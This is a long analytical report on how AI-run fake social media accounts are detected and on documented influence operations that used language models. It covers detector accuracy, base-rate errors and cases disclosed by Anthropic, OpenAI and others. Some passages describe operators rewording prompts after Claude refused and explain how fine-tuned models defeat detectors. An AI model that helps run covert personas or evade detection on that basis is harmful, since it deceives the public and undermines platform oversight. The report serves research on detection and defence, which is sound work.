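Posts that real people write with AI help are especially hard to tell from an AI-run persona's posts, because the wording can look the same. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, had two AI models rewrite six real posts from before 2020, then showed 214 people a mixture of originals and rewrites. Participants judged 49% of the posts correctly and tended to assume human authorship when they were unsure. All the posts began with a real author, so even a perfect detector of AI wording would have flagged real people.

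### Two networks that gave themselves away

Some operators of early AI-run accounts exposed them by accidentally posting ChatGPT's refusals, in which it often described itself as an AI language model. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of these accounts were not bots; in a sample of 100, about 76 probably belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output.

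Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three dubious websites. Yang and Menczer followed those links to identify 1,140 accounts, which they named "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency and used stolen selfies. Among their recent posts, 1,205 revealed that a language model had written them, and 81% of these were refusals of requests for harmful or hateful material. Harmless requests would have produced ordinary posts instead of refusals, so the 81% does not show that the network mainly dealt in hatred.

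A year later, Clemson University researchers Linvill and Warren found a political network on X with at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts (*Digital Yard Signs*, 2024). The accounts posed as conservatives and posted only replies to other people, mostly about the 2024 US elections. They also talked about sports, probably as camouflage. By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. A typical reply got a few dozen views.

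In May 2024, one of the accounts told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. From June, posts included the name of Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, and some ended with a note on how the text met its instructions. One note said the reply assumed the user wanted a right-wing perspective. These leaks are strong evidence of which model wrote a post and what the operator asked for, but they don't show who the operator was. Linvill and Warren thought a domestic campaign was possible, if not likely, because of the races and issues the accounts focused on.

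Such slips now expose only careless operators, because anyone who checks posts before publishing will remove an AI refusal, as Yang and Menczer expected in 2023. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample, and the networks that investigators found through slips may be clumsier than the ones they have missed.

### What readers can recognise

Unless an account makes a revealing mistake, most people do little better than guess. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50 to 52% accuracy. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. People who use language models for writing every day did much better, so their suspicions may deserve more weight than those of casual readers.

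*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people can recognise a group discussion in which one model imitates all the participants. It used real Reddit threads from December 2023. For each thread, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote a replacement for every comment, keeping the same structure, usernames and approximate word counts. Participants saw the real and artificial threads side by side and chose the one they thought was human.

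203 people made 1,205 judgements, of which 61% were correct. They were right 66% of the time with GPT-4o but only 56% with Llama. Longer threads did not make the task reliably easier. More than 80% of the 58 people who did best mentioned style, such as overly polished sentences or a lack of slang.

The test probably overstates how well readers spot artificial threads in daily life. Participants knew that exactly one of the two threads was artificial, while someone scrolling through replies has no such hint and no human version for comparison. The models also ran on simple instructions, without individual personas. But the threads covered subjects such as food, health and sport, and the models' politeness might be easier to notice in a political argument.

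### What software can recognise in the text

Automatic detectors look for statistical patterns in wording and can work very well when the model that wrote the text is known. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 posts on eleven disputed topics, including abortion, Brexit and climate change. They used four OpenAI and Meta models, in their standard form and after further training on ordinary tweets (fine-tuning). They then tested detectors on sets that were half human-written and half machine-written.

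The best detector identified standard GPT-4o's posts with 99.9% accuracy when trained on examples from that model. For a fine-tuned GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 71.6%, even with training examples from the fine-tuned model. Investigators would not normally have examples from an operator's private model, and when the detector was trained on standard GPT-4o instead, it was right about 50% of the time on the fine-tuned model's posts. GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5% accuracy on standard GPT-4o to 49.4% on the fine-tuned version, and human readers fell from 61.2% to 53.9%.

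These results cover only short English posts from older models. They show that a detector's "human" verdict is weak evidence of a human author if the operator may have used a fine-tuned model.

Short posts make detection less reliable, even without fine-tuning. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of 200-token human passages (tokens are words or pieces of words) can have a very different error rate at 20 tokens, because scores for short human texts often vary more. It also cites a test of 13 detectors whose false-positive rates (the share of human texts wrongly flagged) ranged from 0% to 100%.

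Synthetic accounts are easier to detect from many posts than from one. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained detectors on AI imitations of real Reddit and Telegram users, then tested them on the fox8 accounts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation). The best AUC was 0.72 for single posts and 0.99 when the team averaged the scores of each account's posts. Twenty posts per account were enough to reach about 0.97.

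The fox8 accounts are easy to detect, though. They used an early version of ChatGPT and had already exposed themselves as bots, and the human tweets used for comparison were years older. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may struggle with more advanced bots and say nobody should use the detectors to ban accounts automatically.

### Profiles, timing and coordination

An account's profile gives evidence that does not depend on how its posts are worded. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared profile and text features on 2,432 older Twitter accounts. Profile features such as account age and follower numbers gave an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for text features. But 46% of the human accounts had a verification badge and only 1% of the bots did, so the test partly compared prominent people with spam accounts. Most accounts in the fox8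 botnet were more than seven years old, so their age alone would not have raised suspicion.

Comparing accounts with one another can reveal more than examining each alone. Each fox8 account followed about 13 others in the network, a number that varied much less than it does in real communities. Two accounts in the network were also about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts outside it that had posted the chatbot phrase. Botometer, a widely used bot detector that scores accounts one at a time, rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human.

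*PromptPasta* (2025), by Alethea, a company that sells detection software, relies mainly on this kind of comparison. Alethea found at least 400 X accounts that mostly promoted figures in the second Trump administration. Most were created in same-day batches, with no major news event to explain the rush. Some shared a profile photo. The accounts posted only replies, mostly on weekdays between 8 am and 8 pm Eastern time, and repeated the same praise in slightly different words.

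Together, these signs are good evidence that the accounts had a common operator. The evidence that AI wrote the posts is weaker. Alethea found one apparent error message and got Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce the same words. Alethea also asked Gemini where the message came from, but a chatbot's guess about the origin of a text is weak evidence. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, which supports the finding that they were fake but not that a language model wrote their posts.

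One group of about 140 accounts had praised Attorney General Pam Bondi for promising to release files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. After the Justice Department announced on 7 July 2025 that it would not release a "client list", some of the accounts defended the decision and others attacked Bondi and Trump. At least one account that had praised Bondi turned against her. Alethea suggests that the language models were reflecting the mood of other users instead of following a fixed script. But an operator who wanted to argue both sides could have produced the same split, and so could two sets of instructions. Real Trump supporters were also quarrelling over the files, so disagreement within a group is poor evidence of whether its members are real.

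Coordination can also be innocent. Fans, campaign volunteers and trade unionists often post the same message at the same hour. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) notes that human activists followed one another in "follow trains" to gain followers quickly, and that some were labelled as bots in Botometer's training data. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on such cases, and particularly on real users who post as often as bots but do not coordinate.

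### Records held by companies

A platform can see which accounts share a device, a network address or a phone number. An AI company can see the instructions used to generate a post, and OpenAI used such records to describe the data-centre campaign and several other networks. These records are often the best evidence because they connect a persona to the person or program running it.

AI companies' records have gaps, however. A company sees only what passes through its own service, so OpenAI's records would not have covered the Clemson network's posts after it switched to Dolphin. Companies also choose what to publish, and outsiders usually cannot check the underlying data. Independent researchers, for their part, have lost free access to Twitter's data. Yang and Menczer found fox8 by searching Twitter's archive, and they warned that this loss might make their work impossible to repeat.

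### Why most flagged accounts may be real people

Suppose 1% of the accounts on a platform are synthetic, and a test catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of real accounts. Among 10,000 accounts, the test flags 95 of the 100 synthetic accounts and 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged accounts, about 16%, are synthetic.

In general, if p is the share of accounts that are synthetic, s the share of those the test catches, and f the share of real accounts it wrongly flags:

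share of flagged accounts that are synthetic = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The same test gives very different results as p changes:

| Accounts that are synthetic | Accounts the test flags | Flagged accounts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

Laboratory tests often resemble the top row. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.46% accuracy on a benchmark built from the fox8 accounts and an equal number of human ones. Even if the system misclassified just 1.54% of bots and 1.54% of people on a platform where 1% of accounts were bots, only about 39% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

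A second test can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Rechecking the 590 flagged accounts with such a test, at the same error rates, would leave about 90 synthetic accounts and 25 real ones, so 78% of the remaining accounts would be synthetic. Two text detectors may well misclassify the same unusual writer, so investigators look for a different kind of evidence, such as shared creation dates.

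In *Framing Influence*, Feehan (2026) examined how well language alone could identify accounts from the Internet Research Agency. At settings that caught 70 to 90% of the Russian accounts, fewer than 1% of flagged accounts were Russian when such accounts made up between 0.1% and 1% of the total. The models had been trained to distinguish American politicians, politically engaged users and ordinary users, not to detect Russian accounts, so a purpose-built detector might do better. The Russian accounts' language also overlapped heavily with that of real Americans.

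### Judging claims about the share of bots

Someone who reports the share of flagged accounts as the share of bots would get nearly the same figure whether 1% of accounts were synthetic or none were. In the middle column of the table, the test flags 5.9% of accounts when 1% are synthetic, 5.1% when 0.1% are, and 5% when none are.

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them:

estimated share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

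If 1% of accounts are synthetic, a test that wrongly flags 5% of real people might flag 5.9% of all accounts. Correcting for the test's errors then gives the right estimate of 1%. But if the researcher believes that the test wrongly flags only 4% of real people, the estimate more than doubles to 2.1%. Few detectors have error rates known that precisely for the users of a particular platform.

A cut-off that works well in testing can perform much worse on ordinary accounts. Yang and Menczer chose one that worked well on a half-bot, half-human set, then applied it to 1,986 randomly selected Twitter accounts. It flagged 815 (41%), but when they examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the cut-off.

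Gallwitz and Kreil found similar problems with Botometer before language models were common. In April 2018 it rated 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later that figure was 0.4%, possibly because someone had added these politicians to its training data. The tool still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 17.7% of Reuters journalists as bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study that reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots in 2017. Using the same cut-off for classing an account as a bot, they got 51.8% in 2019. They inspected hundreds of accounts flagged in this and other research and found no automated account that posed as a person to sway opinion.

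Botometer also missed many automated accounts, so Twitter may still have had such bots. It rated 60.7% of one collection of known bots as human. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reports that an earlier version of Botometer caught more than 90% of some kinds of spambot and under 3% of another. A count based on such a tool can be too high or too low.

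Wang and colleagues cite the often-repeated estimate that 9 to 15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the 15% came from an early version of Botometer, and nobody had checked the results by hand. Later versions used 15% as a starting assumption when calculating how likely an account was to be a bot, so a new count based on those probabilities would partly reproduce the old estimate.

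### The cost of a false accusation

An error rate that suits one purpose may be unacceptable for another. An investigator who will examine every flagged account can work with a list in which only 16% of the accounts are synthetic. A platform that suspended every account on that list would silence about five real people for each synthetic persona it removed. Those people would have few ways to prove they are real, short of an identity check.

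Some people are more likely than others to be mistaken for AI. Detectors tend to flag writing by non-native speakers, who also have good reason to use AI for help with the language. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The difference is small, and some of the flagged posts may have come from AI.

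Users can also grow more suspicious. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied a year of activity in a Reddit community that judges whether images and videos are real. The community's collective verdicts were right 72% of the time when the person posting knew the answer. Members tended to call real material fake, and this bias grew over the year. The study did not cover text, so it is only indirect evidence about accusations in political arguments.

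*How Short Is Too Short?* proposes that detectors report "not enough text" instead of a verdict when a passage is too brief to judge. That will often be the right answer for a single angry reply from an unfamiliar account.

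## What known networks of synthetic accounts did and whom they reached

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, platforms and journalists exposed more than a dozen influence operations that relied on language models. Most drew little response from real people. The few that reached a wider public did so mostly through radio stations, news outlets and hired staff, and less through invented social media accounts.

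### The Breakout Scale

Investigators commonly rate an operation's spread on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, a researcher who later joined OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | It stays within one community on one platform |
| Two | It runs on several platforms without spreading beyond its own accounts, or reaches several communities on one platform |
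| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream news media repeat its claims |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people pass its claims on |
| Six | It leads to a policy response, some other concrete action or a call for violence |

The ratings measure where a message travelled, not how many people saw or believed it. A false story can reach Category Four if a small radio station with few listeners repeats it, while a post read by a million members of one community could stay in Category One. Private conversations hardly affect a rating, however persuasive they are.

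### Nine operations that Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, found among its own users. Anthropic identified the operators from their prompts, documents and account records, and sometimes from outside tips, and it rated eight of the nine operations.

| Operator, according to Anthropic | Audience | Accounts and outlets | Category |
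|---|---|---|---|
| One unidentified person | Kenyans | A cluster of X accounts | One |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Readers on six continents | About 70 news sites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | Malaysian voters | About 1,000 X accounts and a news site | Two |
| People linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Iranians at home and abroad | The group's own media, Instagram accounts and a copy of an activist's Telegram account | Two |
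| Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions | Iranians and foreigners | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, and accounts elsewhere | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League party | Video channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Critics and rivals of the UAE, and international bodies | About 300 influencer accounts and a false human-rights group | Three |
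| A Russian-speaking media coordinator | People in the Central African Republic | A radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four |

In the ninth case, four users working with Russian state media used Claude for editing. Some of the text it produced aired in broadcasts, and one Telegram post that matched its text had about 2,000 views.

Companies apply the scale differently. When OpenAI rated an Iranian operation in early 2025, it described Category Two as activity on several platforms with no evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content. That operation's X account had 157 followers. The Bangladeshi operation seems to fit the same description, because Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried the videos. Anthropic nevertheless put it in Category Three. A one-category difference between two companies' reports may therefore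 mean little.

### Influence for hire

A year earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a business that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, none of them the United States. Each account had an invented identity and its own political leaning. When an account came across someone else's post, Claude decided whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore it, based on the client's political aims. Claude also wrote the comments.

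The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though that figure doesn't show how many people replied or took any notice. None of the content went viral, and the operator does not seem to have wanted it to. The accounts promoted moderate political views and sought steady, long-term contact rather than angry reactions. Claude responded to what other people posted, but Anthropic describes no way for it to learn from the likes and replies its own comments received.

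The clients' messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm a link to any government. OpenAI later linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025, apparently this one, to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". If it was the same operation, the operator lost access to OpenAI's models and continued with Anthropic's.

LKM, the French agency, worked on a larger scale. It used Claude to write original articles for its sites and to rewrite real journalists' stories, sometimes giving one story opposite political slants for different audiences or adding politics to stories that had none. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda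 within three minutes of one another.

Anthropic suspects that a customer with a stake in that conflict paid for some of the work, but could not confirm it. Only 318 of the articles, under 4%, were about Congo. The network took different political positions in different places, which fits a company that writes whatever its clients order. Most of the content Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and some of the X accounts' followers were also fake. LKM wrote the articles partly to improve the sites' search rankings, which may have mattered more to it than replies.

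The Kenyan operator decided on the topics, talking points and hashtags, then had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 posts that sounded like spontaneous remarks by ordinary people. Claude mainly contributed volume and a natural tone. Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic concluded that the political posts had failed to reach real people.

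### Reactions that a network supplies itself

The Turkish company BBS sold social media reactions from fake accounts. Its platform, built with Claude's help, could use census data and millions of voter records to target messages at each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its messages focused on race, religion and royalty. A dashboard counted the likes and views the fake accounts had produced for each politician, and users could set how many artificial views each politician should receive.

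Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister and reports no evidence that he knew of it. The dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official, but these came from the seller's own software, and Anthropic could not verify them. BBS also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

The apparent engagement on such a dashboard is the network's own activity, so an operator who used it to choose better messages would be learning from its own accounts. Fake views may still affect real people. X ranks posts by predicted reactions, so a high view count does not directly raise a post's ranking, but it can make a politician look popular to anyone who sees the count.

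Fake reactions also make it harder for investigators to judge an operation's reach. In the operation OpenAI named "Sneer Review", two TikTok videos received 25,000 likes in total, and posts by the main X account typically had around 10,000 views. But the network itself had written many of the comments with ChatGPT. OpenAI said the operation would rate at the low end of Category Three if the likes and views were real, and lower if most of them were fake too.

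### Operators who test messages by hand

The clearest evidence that reactions guided an operation's staff comes from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the group behind the data-centre campaign asked ChatGPT to edit its work reports. One, about Facebook, proposed believable everyday personas, a mixture of unpaid posts and adverts, and "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". This is the operator loop, with people studying the results and ChatGPT doing the writing.

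A plan in a work report is weaker evidence than a record of tests. OpenAI does not show that results from one batch changed the next, and it found no evidence that the campaign had spread in any meaningful way beyond its own activity. An operator needs reactions to learn which posts provoke anger, and a campaign that does not spread gets few. If one version of a post gets no likes and another gets one, the difference is probably chance. An Iranian operation that posed as Latin Americans online had this problem. OpenAI rated it Category One and reported that its typical tweets had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

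A second Chinese group in OpenAI's June report produced short comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy. One user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The group's prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify the institution behind the group. Accounts connected to the group also falsely claimed that hackers had obtained their ChatGPT data. OpenAI rated this activity Category One.

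OpenAI has an interest in both cases, because one campaign opposed the data centres that its business needs and the other attacked the company by name. But some of the evidence comes from outside OpenAI's records. The accounts that quoted one post had all appeared in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X seems to have suspended them without prompting from OpenAI.

### Accounts run by AI agents

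The New York Times investigation of September 2026 described more automated operations, in which AI agents ran the accounts. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of much of the article, groups in Iran, China and Israel turned Chinese open models into agents that opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts. US officials and security researchers traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to those countries' governments and two others to Israeli companies. The officials spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check how they reached these conclusions.

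The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary people in large American cities. They spread popular memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers during the first half of 2026, far more than most exposed networks have had. But a follower may never see a post, one person may follow several accounts, and some followers may be fake. The officials and researchers called the agent-run campaigns crude.

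One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. A US security official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts and commented on Israel's national election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns. According to The Jerusalem Post, its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not been very successful at raising engagement.

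Posting on both sides fits the experiment Sellek describes, but it would also fit an attempt to stir up an argument. Even if the purpose was research, Israelis discussing a real election would have been talking to machines without knowing it. Sellek's account also conflicts with the claim that agents handled every stage, because the company, not the agents, bought the accounts.

In an August report, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, but it gave no details of them. It called the new methods a "technically significant development" and wrote that automated systems could now "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". "Adapt" might mean that an agent changes its posts according to the reactions they get, but it could equally mean that the agent translates posts for another country or rewords them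 to avoid removal. The Times investigation does not establish which is meant, so these campaigns are good evidence of automation but weak evidence of learning from engagement.

In one of Anthropic's cases, in Bangladesh, a program prompted Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. The operator wanted the stories "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow. Other software turned the text into videos, and a script could schedule them on YouTube a month in advance. The operator's 29 Claude accounts had generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories by the time Anthropic banned them. The process needed little human attention, but it had no obvious way to use audience reactions. The operator had decided beforehand that an aggressive tone would work, and videos prepared a month ahead could not reflect recent comments.

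The operation linked to the MEK used a shared agent with a lasting memory, where staff stored approved sources, banned words and instructions on running accounts. They had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations with his contacts while posing as him. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know. In one instance the impersonating accounts sent a false news headline to more than 30 people at once. The agent could write without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved content. The operation stayed in Category Two because it spread little beyond the group's own media. That rating does not measure how much someone may trust a message from a friend.

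Claude refused some requests in these cases, including one from the Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic for help naming real people as militants, and it objected to a defamatory dossier in the Malaysian case. The operators often reworded the request or settled for something milder. An operator who runs an open model can remove such refusals altogether, and officials told the Times that most of the agent-run campaigns had done so.

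### Where operations found a real audience

AI made posts easier to produce, but Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that operators still struggle to get them in front of people in a way that seems credible. Later cases largely support this.

In the Central African Republic, the coordinator used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary force Wagner had set up in 2017. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, wrote the criteria for scoring the staff's articles, and advised the operators on whom to keep or dismiss. Anthropic traced the coordinator to Politology, a Russian influence organisation that grew out of Wagner. The operation reached Category Four because of the station's daily broadcasts. The station would have had its listeners even if a model had not written the scripts.

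The operation that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" received the highest rating of any of these operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian group that ran a supposed Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark, the source of the operation's name. The group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see the group use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

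The center hired researchers in Latin America, who wrote most of what it published. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they apparently did not know they were working for Russians and did their research in good faith. Their manager, Mia Clark, was therefore an unusual synthetic persona, because it mainly deceived the center's own staff.

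The group also made false recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes one from May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. In another, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

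The fact-checks and official denials that OpenAI cites are better evidence of reach than a view count, because outsiders produced them. They show that journalists and officials thought the claims worth answering, but not how many Bolivians believed the recording. Some people may have heard of it only through the denial. The group also claimed successes in its own reports, but staff writing to a superior have good reason to exaggerate.

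"Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report, reached readers by persuading real editors to publish its articles. It invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to revise articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Almost 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that one of the invented writers, Ervin B. Hoskins, had a column in a small Florida newspaper and similar articles in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. OpenAI thought the operation resembled a commercial firm working for a client, but did not name one.

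The articles often drew little reaction from readers, but the operation rated Category Four because established outlets had published them. When an editor printed Hoskins, he gained credibility that 1,000 unknown accounts on X could not have given him, and he needed no likes or shares to get it. If engagement guided this operation at all, the operation mainly targeted a few editors.

Some false institutes had no real researchers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. About six weeks later, OpenAI exposed the Social Research Center and contrasted the center's mostly original work with that of another Russian-linked think tank it had recently uncovered, apparently the Burke Institute.

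### Accounts that earn money from engagement

The operations described so far served a client or a political cause, so their operators could accept few reactions if the message was right. Someone who is paid for each reaction has no such reason to settle for few. X began sharing advertising revenue with popular accounts in 2023, and in October 2024 it announced that it would base the payments on engagement from its paying subscribers. Unless a platform discounts angry replies, they can earn an account's owner as much as grateful ones. The owner can therefore profit from an argument without having a view on it or caring who wins.

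People made money from other countries' political disputes long before they had language models. The Kosovan and Macedonian operators who ran popular American Facebook pages in 2019 mostly copied posts that had already done well. A model makes such work cheaper. In an invented example, an account earns $8 a month and takes a person two hours a month to run, which few people would bother to do. If a model can run it for $1 a month, an owner with 100 such accounts makes $700 a month. Automation could therefore make such accounts worth running. LKM's sites averaged about 127 articles each, which suggests that producing the text is no longer much of an obstacle.

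Operators who run accounts for income can also measure their success directly, because they regularly see how much they earn, while political operators have to guess from likes whether a post is helping their cause. This makes it easier to try a post about immigrants one week and one about cyclists the next, and to continue with whichever topic pays better. AI companies mostly publish cases of political deception, which give little idea of how many accounts already work this way.

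Platforms also run their own artificial characters, such as the chat characters that Meta retrained partly on users' reactions. These are openly artificial, so they are not synthetic personas, but they are the best-documented case of live reactions feeding back into a model. None of the covert operations described here has been shown to do this. Meta had an advantage over outside operators because it owned the model, the platform and the records of what users did.

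### What the exposed cases leave out

The known operations are not a representative sample, because careless operators are easier to catch. ChatGPT's refusals exposed some networks, for example. Operators who use a commercial chatbot also leave their prompts with a company that looks for misuse. Several people in these cases named their employers to Claude or uploaded internal documents to ChatGPT. Groups that avoid such mistakes may be more skilled in other ways, and perhaps better at finding an audience.

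What investigators can learn depends most on which model the operator uses. OpenAI says that Chinese strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises open Chinese models running on the operator's own machines, where no AI company can see the prompts or cut off access. Investigators then have to start from the accounts, as the officials in the Times investigation apparently did, and they learn much less about what the operator asked the model for and whether anyone studied the results.

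AI companies have the opposite problem. Anthropic can watch an operator plan a campaign and write its posts, but says it can't see what happens once the operation goes live and then depends on public posts, platforms and outside researchers. It could not identify all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi videos, or establish how much genuine engagement the MEK-linked accounts had received. "No evidence of an audience" may therefore mean that nobody watched, or that the company could not find the viewers.

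Early discovery also lowers the ratings. Anthropic banned the French operator before the network could build a real audience, so its Category Two rating covers only a campaign that was cut short. Nobody knows whether the network would have reached more people a year later. Averages of published ratings should be read with the same caution, because companies try to stop operations before they grow.

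Other biases make synthetic personas look stronger. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, so many duller failures probably went unpublished. AI companies also gain some credit from catching impressive adversaries, and a firm such as BBS will exaggerate its product's power to customers. The published cases could therefore understate or overstate the strength of synthetic personas.

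Dark Clark's source went unidentified for months. Fact-checkers were examining one of its false claims in March 2026, and the Bolivian government denied another in May. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, nobody had attributed the campaigns to Russia before OpenAI's report in October. The link came from reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to write for their superior. If the operators had written those reports themselves, the recordings might still have no known author.

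## How to estimate the effect on opinion and debate

Suppose a town is arguing about a new cycle lane, and an operator fills the town's Facebook group with fake residents who oppose it. The campaign could affect the town in four ways. Some residents might turn against the lane. Others might keep their view but wrongly conclude that most of their neighbours oppose it. The group might spend a month quarrelling about cyclists instead of discussing the school roof. Or residents might hear about the fake accounts and stop believing that strangers in the group are real.

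Any of these can happen without the others, and each calls for different evidence.

| Effect | Good evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Changed opinions | People who saw the posts by random assignment answer questions about the issue differently some weeks later | Views, likes or angry replies |
| False sense of what others think | People who saw the posts misjudge how many others hold a view, and people who didn't see them misjudge it less | A large number of posts on one side |
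| Changed agenda or tone | Real people's posts, searches or news stories shift when the campaign starts | The campaign's own posts |
| Lost trust that others are real | People who met the accounts, or read about them, dismiss more real users as fake | A general decline in trust |

### From reach to average opinion

A rough estimate of the effect on opinion needs only two numbers:

average change = share of the public reached × average change among those reached

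If a campaign reaches 1% of the public and moves each of those people by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the public's average moves by 0.02 points, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The Iranian accounts that US officials described in 2026 had nearly 80,000 followers. Even if every follower were a different American adult and moved by 2 points, the national average would move by about 0.0006 points.

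A national average can hide a large local effect. Suppose AI-run personas shift the views of 1% of people in a country of 10 million, or 100,000 people, by an average of two points on an opinion scale. The national average moves by 0.02 points. If those people all live in one city of 200,000, the average there moves by one point, fifty times as much.

A small number of people can also decide a close vote. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, the campaign reaches 10,000 of them, and one in fifty of those changes sides. Each of these 200 people takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap changes by 400. That wouldn't change the result of most referendums, but it could reverse one decided by 300 votes.

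The estimate also leaves out people who hear the message second-hand. If newspapers repeat the claim to another 20% of the public, and those readers move by a quarter of a point, they add 0.05 points to the average, which is two and a half times the direct effect.

Counting every view of a post as a separate, persuadable person makes the estimate too high. Average opinion can also stay the same while people become more divided. If a post makes supporters of a cycle lane 2 points more favourable and an equal number of opponents 2 points less favourable, the average doesn't change, but the gap between the two groups grows by 4 points.

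### The Russian accounts of 2016

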